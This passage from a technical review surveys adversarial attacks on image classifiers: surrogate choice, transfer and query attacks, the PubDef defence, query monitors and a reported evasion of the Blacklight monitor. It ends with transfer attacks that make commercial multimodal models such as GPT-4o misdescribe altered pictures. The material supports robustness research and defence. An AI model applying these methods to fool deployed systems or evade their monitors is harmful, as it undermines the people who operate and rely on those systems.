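The best evidence that the attacks are immature is how much they improve with a different surrogate. Djilani and colleagues replaced the undefended surrogates with an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2 and, for the hybrid attacks, also a robust Swin-B. The success rate of BASES on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, and that of GHOST, a transfer attack that randomly varies its surrogate, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. The target was the same, so testing only with undefended surrogates would have overstated how much secrecy protects it.

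BASES could probably improve further. It apparently had only two robust surrogates, and Cai and colleagues had found that the attack did much worse with four surrogates than with ten or twenty. The Square Attack was also limited to 1,000 queries, which is few given that its successes on an undefended ResNet-50 took 652 on average. GFCS falls back on random directions when its surrogates' gradients fail, but nobody ran it with robust surrogates against these targets.

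Small technical choices also affect how often an attack succeeds. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) ran nominally the same transfer attack in two software libraries, using the same robust surrogate and the same undefended Swin-B as the target. It succeeded on 68.6% of images in one library and 42.2% in the other. The libraries have different defaults for the number of steps, the step size and image preprocessing.

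Jiang and Chen also found that random resizing, a common default in transfer attacks, weakens robust surrogates. The attacker randomly shrinks and pads the picture before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. Against undefended targets at 16/255, resizing raised the success rate of an undefended surrogate from 44.0% to 58.6% but lowered that of a robust one from 76.0% to 65.7%. They suggest that resizing averages out noise in the gradient, and that a robust model's gradient has little noise to remove. But resizing probably explains little of the gap for robust targets, because in RobustBlack the attacks with and without it differed by at most 1.4 points when both surrogate and target were robust.

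There is also evidence that the protection is real. When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES and TREMBA four times as many iterations against the robust ResNet-50, their success rates were still only 2.6% and 5.2%. But these runs used undefended surrogates, so they mainly show that more iterations cannot make up for a bad surrogate.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacking each of four adversarially trained networks with each of the other three as the surrogate. They used 500 pictures that every network classified correctly and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Projected gradient descent using the target's own weights succeeded on 14% to 42% of pictures, depending on the network. The same attack using another robust network's weights succeeded on 5.8% on average. OPS, the strongest transfer attack in their tests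 on undefended models, had about the same success rate, 5.9%.

On average, the transfer rate was about 18% of the target's white-box rate, so an attacker using another robust model's weights lost roughly four fifths of the white-box attack's successes. The true loss is probably larger, because ten steps of projected gradient descent is a weaker white-box attack than AutoAttack. The same simple attack transferred less well between undefended networks. When run on an undefended ResNet-50, it fooled that network on every picture but fooled three other undefended networks on only 2.8% of them.

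The 12.55% on Swin-L may also be about as good as an attacker can expect from a few surrogates. The Swin-B surrogate has a similar design to the target, and the same developers made both models using the same kind of training. An attacker facing a company's private model may not have a surrogate this similar.

The owner could help decide between the two explanations by training the target a second time, with the same data and method but different random choices, and giving the attacker the second model's weights. If attacks computed on the second model succeeded against the target almost as often as AutoAttack does, attackers would lack only a good surrogate, and secrecy would protect the target only until someone published one. If they succeeded much less often, the remaining weaknesses would depend on the target's particular weights, and transfer attacks could not easily find them.

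Query attacks need a separate test because they don't depend on surrogates. Researchers could run the Square Attack and the strongest hybrid attacks with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries and see whether the success rate levels off below AutoAttack's. If it kept rising, secrecy would mostly increase the number of queries an attack needs.

The evidence so far suggests that the protection is real but weaker than the table implies. A fifteenfold improvement from changing the surrogate is a sign that the field is immature. Still, even a surrogate closely related to Swin-L, combined with feedback from the target, achieved less than half the white-box success rate.

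### Matching the surrogate to the target

Fenaux and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how to choose a surrogate. They used only transfer attacks, and took their attack budgets and defended models from RobustBench. The defended models use several kinds of defence. The table gives the share of pictures that the targets misclassified, averaged over nine attacks.

| Data and surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
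|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended surrogate | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended surrogate | 25.3% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, no attack | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended surrogate | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, defended surrogate | 31.3% | 32.3% |

A matching surrogate works better in every case, but the average advantage is small for defended targets, partly because no transfer attack does much damage to them and partly because the averages include some very weak attacks. VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks, raised the error rate of defended ImageNet models by 8.1 points with a defended surrogate and by 1.7 points with undefended surrogates.

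A defended surrogate's robustness seems to have little effect on the attack's success. Fenaux and colleagues picked ten defended CIFAR-10 models, ranging from the weakest to the strongest against AutoAttack, and used each as a surrogate against the other defended models. For all nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, these results can't rule out a moderate effect.

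LGV helps test whether robustness itself makes the difference. Before attacking, it trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, without adversarial examples. Djilani and colleagues found that this reduced their WideResNet's robust accuracy to zero, while the variants that GHOST made from the same network kept about 52%. LGV then fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 81% of pictures and Swin-L on only 1.6%, while GHOST fooled them on 18% and 8%. Both attacks started from the same robust network, so its architecture and original training data can't explain the contrast. The attacks differ in other ways too, but the result strongly suggests that a surrogate has to stay robust to be useful against a robust target.

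Djilani and colleagues compared the gradients of surrogate and target models on 1,000 images. They found that the gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of undefended ones, even when the architectures were very different. Wang and colleagues found that robust networks were sensitive to changes in similar parts of an image, mostly on the main object, while the pixels that undefended networks were sensitive to were scattered and overlapped little from one network to another.

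### Keeping the defence itself secret

If attackers benefit from matching the surrogate to the target, an owner might gain by hiding whether a model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to measure this gain. In their game, the owner deploys either a defended or undefended model, and the attacker computes adversarial examples on a defended or undefended surrogate. The attacker's payoff is the share of pictures the target gets wrong.

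They compared two versions of the game. With secrecy, both sides choose at the same time, and each may choose at random with whatever probabilities work best. Without it, the owner commits to one model, and the attacker sees the choice before picking a surrogate. The difference between the two payoffs is the attacker's advantage from knowing which model the owner chose.

For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the payoffs are:

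| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Without secrecy, the owner's best choice is a defended model. The attacker responds with a defended surrogate and causes errors on 36.41% of pictures. With secrecy, the owner does best by using an undefended model 21.53% of the time. An attacker with an undefended surrogate then expects

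$$0.2153 \times 58.16 + 0.7847 \times 30.01 \approx 36.07$$

and the same sum for a defended surrogate also gives 36.07. The attacker can't do better with either, so secrecy saves the owner 0.34 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, secrecy doesn't help against VNI-FGSM because the owner does better with a defended model whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The attacker can therefore predict that the owner will use one.

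This knowledge gave the attacker an advantage with five of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10, by an average of 0.46 points, and with six of the nine on ImageNet, by an average of 0.33. Including the attacks where the advantage was zero, the average was 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on ImageNet. The largest advantage for any single attack was 1.04 points.

A real attacker would also choose the best attack, and Fenaux and colleagues analysed that game too. The advantage of knowing was then zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet, or nine images out of 5,000.

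They conclude that concealing a model's defence can benefit its owner, and that transparency can conflict with security even when it reveals something this minor. The calculation supports the claim that transparency sometimes does harm, but the harm is so small that almost any benefit of openness, such as letting customers or outside researchers check that the defence works, would outweigh it.

The advantage is small because a sensible attacker rarely uses a mismatched surrogate, though doing so can weaken the attack considerably. Owners who worry about attacks usually defend their models, so the attacker assumes a defence. In the ImageNet game where the attacker also picks the attack, the attacker's best strategy uses a defended surrogate about 96% of the time.

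Secrecy protects a model better against an attacker who defaults to undefended surrogates, as most published evaluations of transfer attacks do. An attacker using VNI-FGSM would lose 6.4 points this way against a defended ImageNet model and 13.8 against a defended CIFAR-10 model. An owner can't count on this for long, though, because the attacker can change surrogates just by downloading another public model.

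An attacker could also discover whether the target is defended with a few queries, though the game doesn't allow them. Suppose the attacker computes ten adversarial examples on undefended CIFAR-10 surrogates with VNI-FGSM and sends them to the target. By the measured averages, an undefended target would misclassify eight or nine of them, and a defended one only one or two.

Fenaux and colleagues suggest that owners could gain more by choosing at random among several defences than by sometimes using an undefended model, but they didn't test this. Wang and colleagues warn that random choice may fail if the defences share weaknesses, since one adversarial example could then fool several of them. The low transfer rates between their adversarially trained networks suggest the idea might still work, at least until attacks improve.

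### Whether published robust models help attackers

Robust surrogates are easy to get because researchers publish their defended models for others to test. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, argue that this creates a risk for everyone else. They adversarially trained 36 networks of different designs and obtained an undefended version of each. For the main test, they used both versions of four small designs as surrogates and both versions of eight larger designs as targets. They computed adversarial examples for 2,000 ImageNet pictures at a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy.

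| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Undefended targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Undefended | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |

Adversarially trained surrogates did more damage to both robust and undefended targets. Awad and colleagues emphasise that robust models were especially vulnerable to attacks built on other robust models, which reduced their accuracy to 13%. But robust targets were also less accurate to begin with. Robust surrogates lowered their accuracy by 51 percentage points, about the same as the 52-point drop for undefended targets.

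The result for undefended targets appears to contradict RobustBlack, where undefended surrogates beat robust ones by an average of 35 percentage points against an undefended ResNet-50. The success rate of the BASES attack, for example, fell from 81% to 18% with robust surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues found the same pattern across 68 undefended ImageNet models.

One difference is that RobustBlack used a much more robust surrogate, a WideResNet, than Awad and colleagues did. Awad and colleagues trained their four surrogates with perturbations of only 2/255, and projected gradient descent at 4/255 reduced the surrogates' accuracy to between 7% and 14%.

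Jiang and Chen tested the effect of training strength directly. They attacked an undefended Swin-B at 16/255, using six surrogate ResNet-50s that differed only in the perturbation budget used in training. Their success rates include images that Swin-B misclassifies without an attack.

| Surrogate's training budget | Success | Success with random resizing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 54.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% |
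| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% |

A slightly robust surrogate works much better against this undefended target than an undefended surrogate does, but the benefit gradually disappears as robustness increases. At 2/255, the training budget that Awad and colleagues used, the surrogate is still almost twice as successful as an undefended one. With random resizing, the undefended surrogate beats the two most robust ones, so whether robustness helps or hurts can depend on the attack's settings.

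Training strength can't be the whole explanation, because every robust surrogate in the table beats the undefended one when random resizing isn't used. The other main difference is how large a change the attack could make. Both studies in which robust surrogates did better against undefended targets allowed changes of 16/255, while RobustBlack and Fenaux et al. allowed 4/255 on ImageNet.

The perturbation budget probably matters because robust and undefended models rely on different features of a picture. Awad and colleagues examined which pixels influenced their networks' predictions. For a picture of an ostrich, the robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while the undefended one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation computed on a robust surrogate therefore has to change the appearance of large parts of the animal. It can do this well enough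 to fool most models at 16/255 but usually not at 4/255, whereas a faint change in texture is enough to fool an undefended model.

With a robust Swin-B as the surrogate, plain projected gradient descent fooled four undefended networks on 78.5% of pictures at a budget of 16/255. Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for the results at this budget, which is that such a large change may simply damage the picture, so that many models fail without sharing any particular weakness. This is plausible, because random noise also succeeded in Mao and colleagues' test of commercial services, at an even larger budget. None of these studies varied both the attack's budget and the surrogate's training strength, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

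The studies agree that published robust models help attackers against robust targets. They help less when the attacker can query the target. Without queries, the best transfer attack on Swin-L in RobustBlack rose from 1.2% with an undefended surrogate to 9.0% with a robust one, which reduced the gap from 24.8 points to 17.0. With queries, an attacker could already reach 8.65% using the Square Attack, so BASES, at 12.55%, reduced the gap only from 17.3 points to 13.4. Against the robust ResNet-18, the Square Attack did better than every attack that used a robust surrogate.

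Public models may be more dangerous to a different kind of defence, purification, which cleans each picture before it reaches an ordinary classifier. Wang and colleagues computed adversarial examples through one purifier and tested them on eight others, which ranged from simple blurring and JPEG compression to diffusion models that regenerate the picture. At 4/255, the attack succeeded on 80.4% of pictures on average. But all the purifiers were paired with the same undefended ResNet-50, and the attacker had its weights, so only the purifier was secret. The experiment shows that hiding the purifier gives little protection once the classifier is known, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work if both were secret.

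## PubDef, a defence that depends on secret weights

Adversarial training prepares a model for attackers who have its weights, but it makes the model much less accurate on unaltered images. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifies 63% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with about 80% for an undefended one. If the weights are secret, much of this loss comes from protecting against an attack that nobody can carry out. PubDef, which Sitawarin and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, gives up this protection to keep the accuracy.

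PubDef is meant to be one of several layers of protection. In their conference slides, Sitawarin and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice covers. Secret weights stop white-box attacks, and random noise or monitoring stops query attacks. None of these stops someone who computes an adversarial example on a downloaded model and sends it once, so PubDef trains the target model to resist that attack.

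### The assumed attacker

The attacker in this scheme can download every public model for the target's task and run any known transfer attack on it, but cannot train or fine-tune a network or use the target's answers to improve an attack. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that training a good surrogate takes data and expertise that may cost more than the attack would earn. They also argue that a single failed attempt may expose the attacker in tasks such as authentication and malware detection, and that other services can limit or monitor queries.

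In a web summary, *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), PubDef's developers concede that this attacker is "weaker" than the ones researchers usually assume. They chose it because transfer from public models takes the fewest resources of any attack, so they expect it to be the most common.

### The game and the training method

Sitawarin and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a surrogate and an attack algorithm. In a small version, the attacker has four surrogates and one algorithm, projected gradient descent. The owner has four models, each trained to resist adversarial examples from one of the surrogates. A model does well against the surrogate it was trained to resist and worse against the others. If both sides choose at random with the best possible probabilities, the owner's accuracy averages 73.0%.

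The owner can do better by training one model against all four surrogates. Such a model got between 90.4% and 96.3% of the altered pictures right, depending on the surrogate. PubDef uses this approach, with the loss

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{i=1}^{sa}\pi_i\,L(f_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv},i}),y)\right]$$

where $s$ is the number of surrogates, $a$ the number of algorithms, and $x_{\mathrm{adv},i}$ the adversarial example from combination $i$. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary pictures. The weight $\pi_i$ is the probability that the attacker uses combination $i$. No efficient method is known for finding the best probabilities and the best model together, so the owner uses a simple rule, such as making all the $\pi_i$ equal or giving more weight to the attacks that currently cause the highest loss.

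In ordinary adversarial training, the developer has to attack the latest version of the model at every step. PubDef's adversarial examples come from public models and don't change during training, so the developer can compute them once in advance. With 50 passes through the data, this roughly halves the training time. The model also has to resist only a few fixed changes to each picture instead of every permitted change, which probably explains why it loses so little accuracy on unaltered pictures.

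Sitawarin and colleagues sort public models into four groups by how their developers trained them:

- ordinary training
- adversarial training with a cap on each pixel value
- adversarial training with a cap on straight-line distance
- training to withstand corrupted images

PubDef trains against one model from each group, generating attacks only with projected gradient descent. For ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (tiny images in 100 classes), it uses three models, because distance-trained models were hard to find. Adding more models hardly helped. On CIFAR-10, training against all 24 public models raised accuracy under attack by about one point but lowered ordinary accuracy by about as much.

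### Results against public models

Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef with 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms, for a total of 264 combinations. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under the most damaging combination.

| Model | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
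| Best adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef was trained against only three or four of the 264 combinations. On ImageNet it kept 70.6% accuracy against those and 63.0% against the worst of the rest, while on CIFAR-10 the gap was less than two points. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transfer attacks all change a picture in a limited number of ways. On three CIFAR-10 pictures, each with 3,072 values, they found that about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation in perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates. Perturbations from ordinary surrogates were much less alike, yet PubDef resisted those too, so similarity between attacks can't be the full explanation.

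The comparison with adversarial training on ImageNet probably makes PubDef look better than it should, because the attacker likely had the adversarially trained model's weights. The list of 24 public ImageNet models includes a robust ResNet-50 that appears to be the baseline itself. The worst attack cut the baseline's accuracy from 63.0% to 36.2%, which means it succeeded on about 43% of the pictures the model had classified correctly. In RobustBlack, the best black-box attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded on only 16%, and an attacker needed the target's weights to reach a rate like 43%. The CIFAR-100 baseline also appears in its own list of surrogates.

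A company that adversarially trained its own ResNet-50 and kept it secret would therefore do better than 36.2%. One of the stronger transfer attacks that Fenaux and colleagues tested lowered the accuracy of defended ImageNet models by 8.1 points on average. The same drop would leave the company's model at about 55% accuracy. PubDef's lead under attack would then be about 8 points instead of 27, though PubDef would still be almost 16 points more accurate on unaltered pictures. The CIFAR-10 baseline isn't on the list of surrogates, so PubDef's 20-point lead there is more trustworthy.

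The worst-case figures are also for an attacker who uses the same combination on every picture. The assumed attacker is allowed to send several versions of one picture, and different attacks fool a model on different pictures, so this attacker should succeed more often than the table shows.

### If the weights leak

All of PubDef's accuracy under attack depends on secrecy. When Sitawarin and colleagues gave the attacker the weights, projected gradient descent reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%, whereas the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in RobustBlack withstood AutoAttack on 56% of pictures. Sitawarin and colleagues consider PubDef unsuitable for models that users install on their own devices, because attackers can extract the weights.

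An owner who discovered a leak could train a replacement that treats the leaked model as one more public surrogate. This might work well, since PubDef is good at resisting attacks from surrogates it was trained against, but nobody seems to have tested it. It wouldn't help an owner who didn't know about the leak.

### If the attacker can send queries

PubDef is also vulnerable to query attacks. On CIFAR-10, the Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 8.8% with 1,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-100, PubDef's accuracy was 0.3%, lower than the undefended model's 1.8%. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 32.3%, compared with 57.6% for the adversarially trained model.

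Sitawarin and colleagues therefore combined PubDef with an existing defence that adds fresh random noise to each picture before the model classifies it. The noise shifts the scores that guide the Square Attack, so the attacker often keeps useless changes and discards useful ones. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with noise strength given as a share of the brightness range.

| Model | Noise | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
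|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Undefended | 0.02 | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarially trained | None | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.02 | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | None | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef | 0.01 | 92.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
| PubDef | 0.02 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

The stronger noise raises PubDef's accuracy after 1,000 queries to 79.8%, but lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures by 7.2 points. The adversarially trained model loses only 0.3 points to the same noise and ends up within a point of PubDef under attack. PubDef's advantage on unaltered pictures shrinks from about 11 points to 4. That is a small advantage for a model that fails completely if its weights leak, unless the owner is mainly worried about transfer attacks.

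The noise may also protect less well against a patient attacker, who can send the same picture repeatedly and average the scores. Averaging 25 answers reduces the noise to a fifth. At 25 queries per change, the attacker can test only 40 changes with 1,000 queries, but 4,000 with 100,000. Researchers still tend to test with few queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), which proposes a newer defence and compares it with this kind of noise, also allows at most 1,000 queries per picture.

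Returning only labels would also slow the attacker down. Sitawarin and colleagues tried a label-only attack with 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10. It needed changes averaging about 12/255 to fool PubDef, compared with 7/255 for the undefended model and 39/255 for the adversarially trained one. PubDef's average is above RobustBench's limit of 8/255, but more queries would make the changes smaller.

Monitoring doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it isn't a sufficient defence by itself. A monitor compares each new query with earlier ones and flags sequences that are suspiciously similar. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, also check whether the scores change over time as they would in an attack. Their detector caught every attack sequence in their main test, with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, against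 42% for an earlier system. But a 6% rate would still produce many false alarms on a busy service, and the researchers also evaded one well-known monitor, Blacklight, with a simple modification of the Boundary Attack.

### If the attacker trains a surrogate

The assumption that attackers can't train a surrogate model is the hardest to defend. Training one requires only suitable inputs and the target model's labels for them, and Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-financed attacker could probably do this and get past PubDef.

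One experiment in the PubDef paper suggests how much damage an unfamiliar surrogate could do. The researchers left one of the four groups out of PubDef's training on CIFAR-10 and remeasured its accuracy under the worst attack.

| Group left out of training | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Ordinary | 83.4% |
| Adversarially trained, cap per pixel | 80.6% |
| Adversarially trained, cap on distance | 60.1% |
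| Trained on corrupted images | 56.9% |

In every case, the worst attack came from a surrogate in the missing group. The last two results are below the adversarially trained model's 68.8%, so failing to anticipate one kind of surrogate can eliminate PubDef's advantage. On ImageNet, neither the training nor the test included any distance-trained models, so PubDef could be weak against them despite its 63.0% result. The owner also has to keep up with new releases, because every robust model that researchers publish is another possible surrogate, as Awad and colleagues warn.

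The most dangerous surrogate might be another model trained with PubDef. PubDef's code and the public models it trains against are available to everyone, so an attacker with suitable data could train one. Fenaux and colleagues found that defended surrogates work better against defended targets, even when the two defences differ. Nobody seems to have published a test of PubDef against attacks from a privately trained copy.

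The published test was in one respect harder than the situation PubDef is designed for, because the surrogates and the target learned from overlapping data. Jalwana and colleagues criticise transfer tests for this overlap. A company with private training data might face public surrogates that resemble its model less closely.

### An independent test

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares 23 transfer attacks on ImageNet, and the version published in 2025 includes PubDef among the targets. The experiments used an undefended ResNet-50 as the standard surrogate, 5,000 pictures that four undefended networks all classified correctly, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows how often some of the attacks succeeded. The two adversarially trained models come from different research groups.

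| Attack | Undefended Inception v3 | PubDef | Adversarially trained, model A | Adversarially trained, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 4.6% | 22.2% | 23.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 43.6% | 48.7% | 22.1% | 61.2% |
| Random resizing (DI) | 69.8% | 85.5% | 22.9% | 62.3% |
| Adversarially trained surrogate (RFA) | 81.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 87.3% |
| Modified surrogate (IAA) | 83.9% | 95.7% | 23.0% | 65.5% |
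| Trained image generator (GAPF) | 99.2% | 99.3% | 23.4% | 67.7% |

Almost every attack fooled PubDef more often than it fooled an undefended Inception v3. This is partly because PubDef and the surrogate are both ResNet-50s, but an attacker can choose a surrogate of the same design. Under most attacks, model A made barely more mistakes than on unaltered pictures.

The generator attack goes beyond PubDef's assumptions because the attacker has to train a network. Random resizing fits those assumptions and was one of the 11 algorithms in PubDef's own test. NAA, which disrupts a surrogate's internal layers, was another. It was the weakest of the 11 on ImageNet in that test but succeeded on 89.2% of pictures here. Sitawarin and colleagues had applied it to an early layer of the surrogate, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that attacks of this type work best on a middle layer. PubDef's test may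 therefore have underestimated some attacks.

The larger budget probably explains much of the difference. RobustBench, the source of PubDef's robust surrogates and baselines, uses 4/255 for ImageNet, and PubDef was probably trained for something similar. Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern at 8/255, still twice RobustBench's limit. Their results show that PubDef doesn't resist larger changes, but they don't contradict the 63.0% at the original budget.

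### Stronger ensembles and hybrid attacks

Sitawarin and colleagues also computed adversarial examples on groups of four public models. On CIFAR-10, PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy against the best of these attacks, so they did less damage than the best attack computed on a single public model. This is surprising, because attacks computed on several models usually work better. The researchers left more sophisticated ways of combining models for later work.

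*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence about such combinations. Its attack draws four models at random from a pool of 20 at every step, which gives much of the benefit of using all 20 with a fifth of the computation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not test it on PubDef, but they did test it on two networks trained with an older defence that also uses adversarial examples from other models. At 16/255, a basic attack with four fixed surrogates fooled them on 78.3% and 69.1% of pictures. Drawing from the pool raised the rates to 93.6% and 89.6%. PubDef might hold up better, because it trains against stronger attacks and more varied models than the older defence.

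No published study seems to have tried a hybrid attack on PubDef either. Such an attack could get past the layered defences, because it takes its directions from public models and needs few enough queries to escape most monitoring. Noise might also hinder it less than the Square Attack, because a hybrid such as GFCS takes large steps that change the scores clearly. But PubDef makes the directions from public models less useful, which could force the attacker back to slow random search. Running GFCS and BASES against PubDef, with and without noise, would be a straightforward test.

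### Tuning for Two Adversaries

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) try to make one model resist both transfer and query attacks. They adjust ordinary training settings instead of training on adversarial examples. The main setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

The two attacks pull this setting in opposite directions. A low learning rate tends to produce a model whose loss curves sharply as the input changes. Its gradients then have little in common with a typical surrogate's, so transfer attacks work less well. But sharp curvature also means that a smaller change can fool the model once the attacker finds the right direction. Zimmer and Karame use a known bound on the size of the perturbation $\delta$ that an attacker needs:

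$$\lVert\delta\rVert \ge \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}-\frac{2\sigma c^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}$$

Here $c$ is how much the loss must rise before the label changes, $g$ is the gradient and $\sigma$ is the curvature. With $c=1$ and a gradient of length 2, doubling the curvature from 0.5 to 1 lowers the bound from 0.375 to 0.25. A query attack can find such a change to the input without a surrogate model.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a transfer attack that used ten surrogates together and a Square Attack limited to 500 queries. They then searched 100 combinations of learning rate and three other settings for the best compromise.

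| Model | No attack | Transfer attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, learning rate 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| One network, learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| One network, best settings found | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Five networks trained on separate data, best settings found | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Adversarially trained | 86% | 69% | 68% |

The best settings improve resistance to transfer attacks greatly and to query attacks slightly. Splitting the data among five networks and averaging their outputs helps further, probably because the networks differ more from one another and from the surrogates. Adversarial training still resists both attacks better, with about the same accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tuning's main advantage is that it takes little computing time, whereas adversarial training can take up to 40 hours on a graphics processor for each model.

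Like PubDef, the method depends on which surrogate the attacker uses. All ten surrogates used default training settings, and an attacker who knew about the defence could try training some with a low learning rate. The benefit is also much smaller on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 21%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 69% to 56% and accuracy under the Square Attack fell from 34% to 23%.

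## Transfer attacks on commercial multimodal models

PubDef is designed for attackers who can download models trained for the same task as the target. Someone attacking GPT, Claude or Gemini has no model that similar to work with. These commercial models are multimodal, meaning they take pictures as well as text and answer in text, and their owners hide the architecture and training data along with the weights. Despite this extra secrecy, an attacker can use a few small public models to make most of them misdescribe a picture, at least at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Using a picture to make them break their safety rules is much harder.

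### Making one picture pass for another

Many multimodal models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, an adapter translates the embedding for a language model, and the language model writes the answer. Encoders give similar embeddings to pictures of similar things. The attacker therefore alters one photograph until several public encoders give it nearly the same embedding as another:

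$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\cos\left(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x_{\mathrm{tar}})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, $x_{\mathrm{tar}}$ is the one to imitate, and $f_1,\dots,f_T$ are the surrogate encoders. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Suppose $x$ shows a dog and $x_{\mathrm{tar}}$ shows a child eating cake. If the commercial model's hidden encoder responds to the same features as the public ones, the model will describe the altered dog photograph as a child eating cake. The attacker needs no scores or queries. The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP, the public model that UnivIntruder used against ordinary classifiers.

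### The scaling law for surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much an attacker gains from more surrogates. (Despite the similar names, this is not the team that attacked Clarifai in 2016.) They began with ordinary classifiers, computing targeted attacks on up to 64 public ImageNet models and testing them on seven others at 8/255. The success rate rose with the number of surrogates $T$ roughly as

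$$\mathrm{ASR} = \alpha\log T + C$$

The slope $\alpha$ depends mainly on the target's architecture, and $C$ on the attack's settings and the class the attacker wants. Suppose an attack using one surrogate succeeds on 20% of pictures, and each doubling of the number of surrogates adds 10 points. The attack then succeeds on 50% with eight surrogates and 80% with 64, so going from eight to 64 adds the same 30 points as going from one to eight. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because in this example it would predict a success rate above 100% with more than 256 surrogates.

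Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about large $T$. If the surrogates are drawn independently at random from a population of models, the loss of the attacker's image, averaged over that population, exceeds the lowest possible loss by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet this condition, because all the classifiers are public models pretrained on ImageNet and so are not independent. The theorem also concerns the loss, not the success rate. The logarithmic relationship was fitted to measurements and is not guaranteed to hold for a commercial model trained on other data.

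Extra surrogates help less if the attacker simply averages their gradients. The gradients of ordinary classifiers point in such different directions that many of them nearly cancel out when averaged. Liu and colleagues avoided this with an algorithm that favours directions that the surrogates' gradients have in common.

The attacks on commercial targets used 12 public CLIP encoders in place of the classifiers. An attack counted as successful if the target's description mentioned the object the attacker wanted, as judged by GPT. The table shows four of the nine targets. The averages cover five objects: cat, car, ship, deer and bird.

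| Target | Cat, 16/255 | Car, 16/255 | Average, 16/255 | Average, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 52% | 86% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 50% | 78% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 88% | 48% | 79% | 38% |

Liu and colleagues summarise these results as success rates of over 90% on GPT-4o and over 80% on other commercial models. Those figures are about right for cats but too high for cars. A stricter measure also required that the picture not look badly corrupted to the judge. At 8/255, the attacks met it on more than 30% of pictures for most objects.

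Liu and colleagues attacked Llama 3.2, an open-weight model, without using its weights. Llama 3.2 was about as hard to fool as the closed models, so hiding the architecture and training data gave those models no visible advantage against this kind of attack.

### M-Attack

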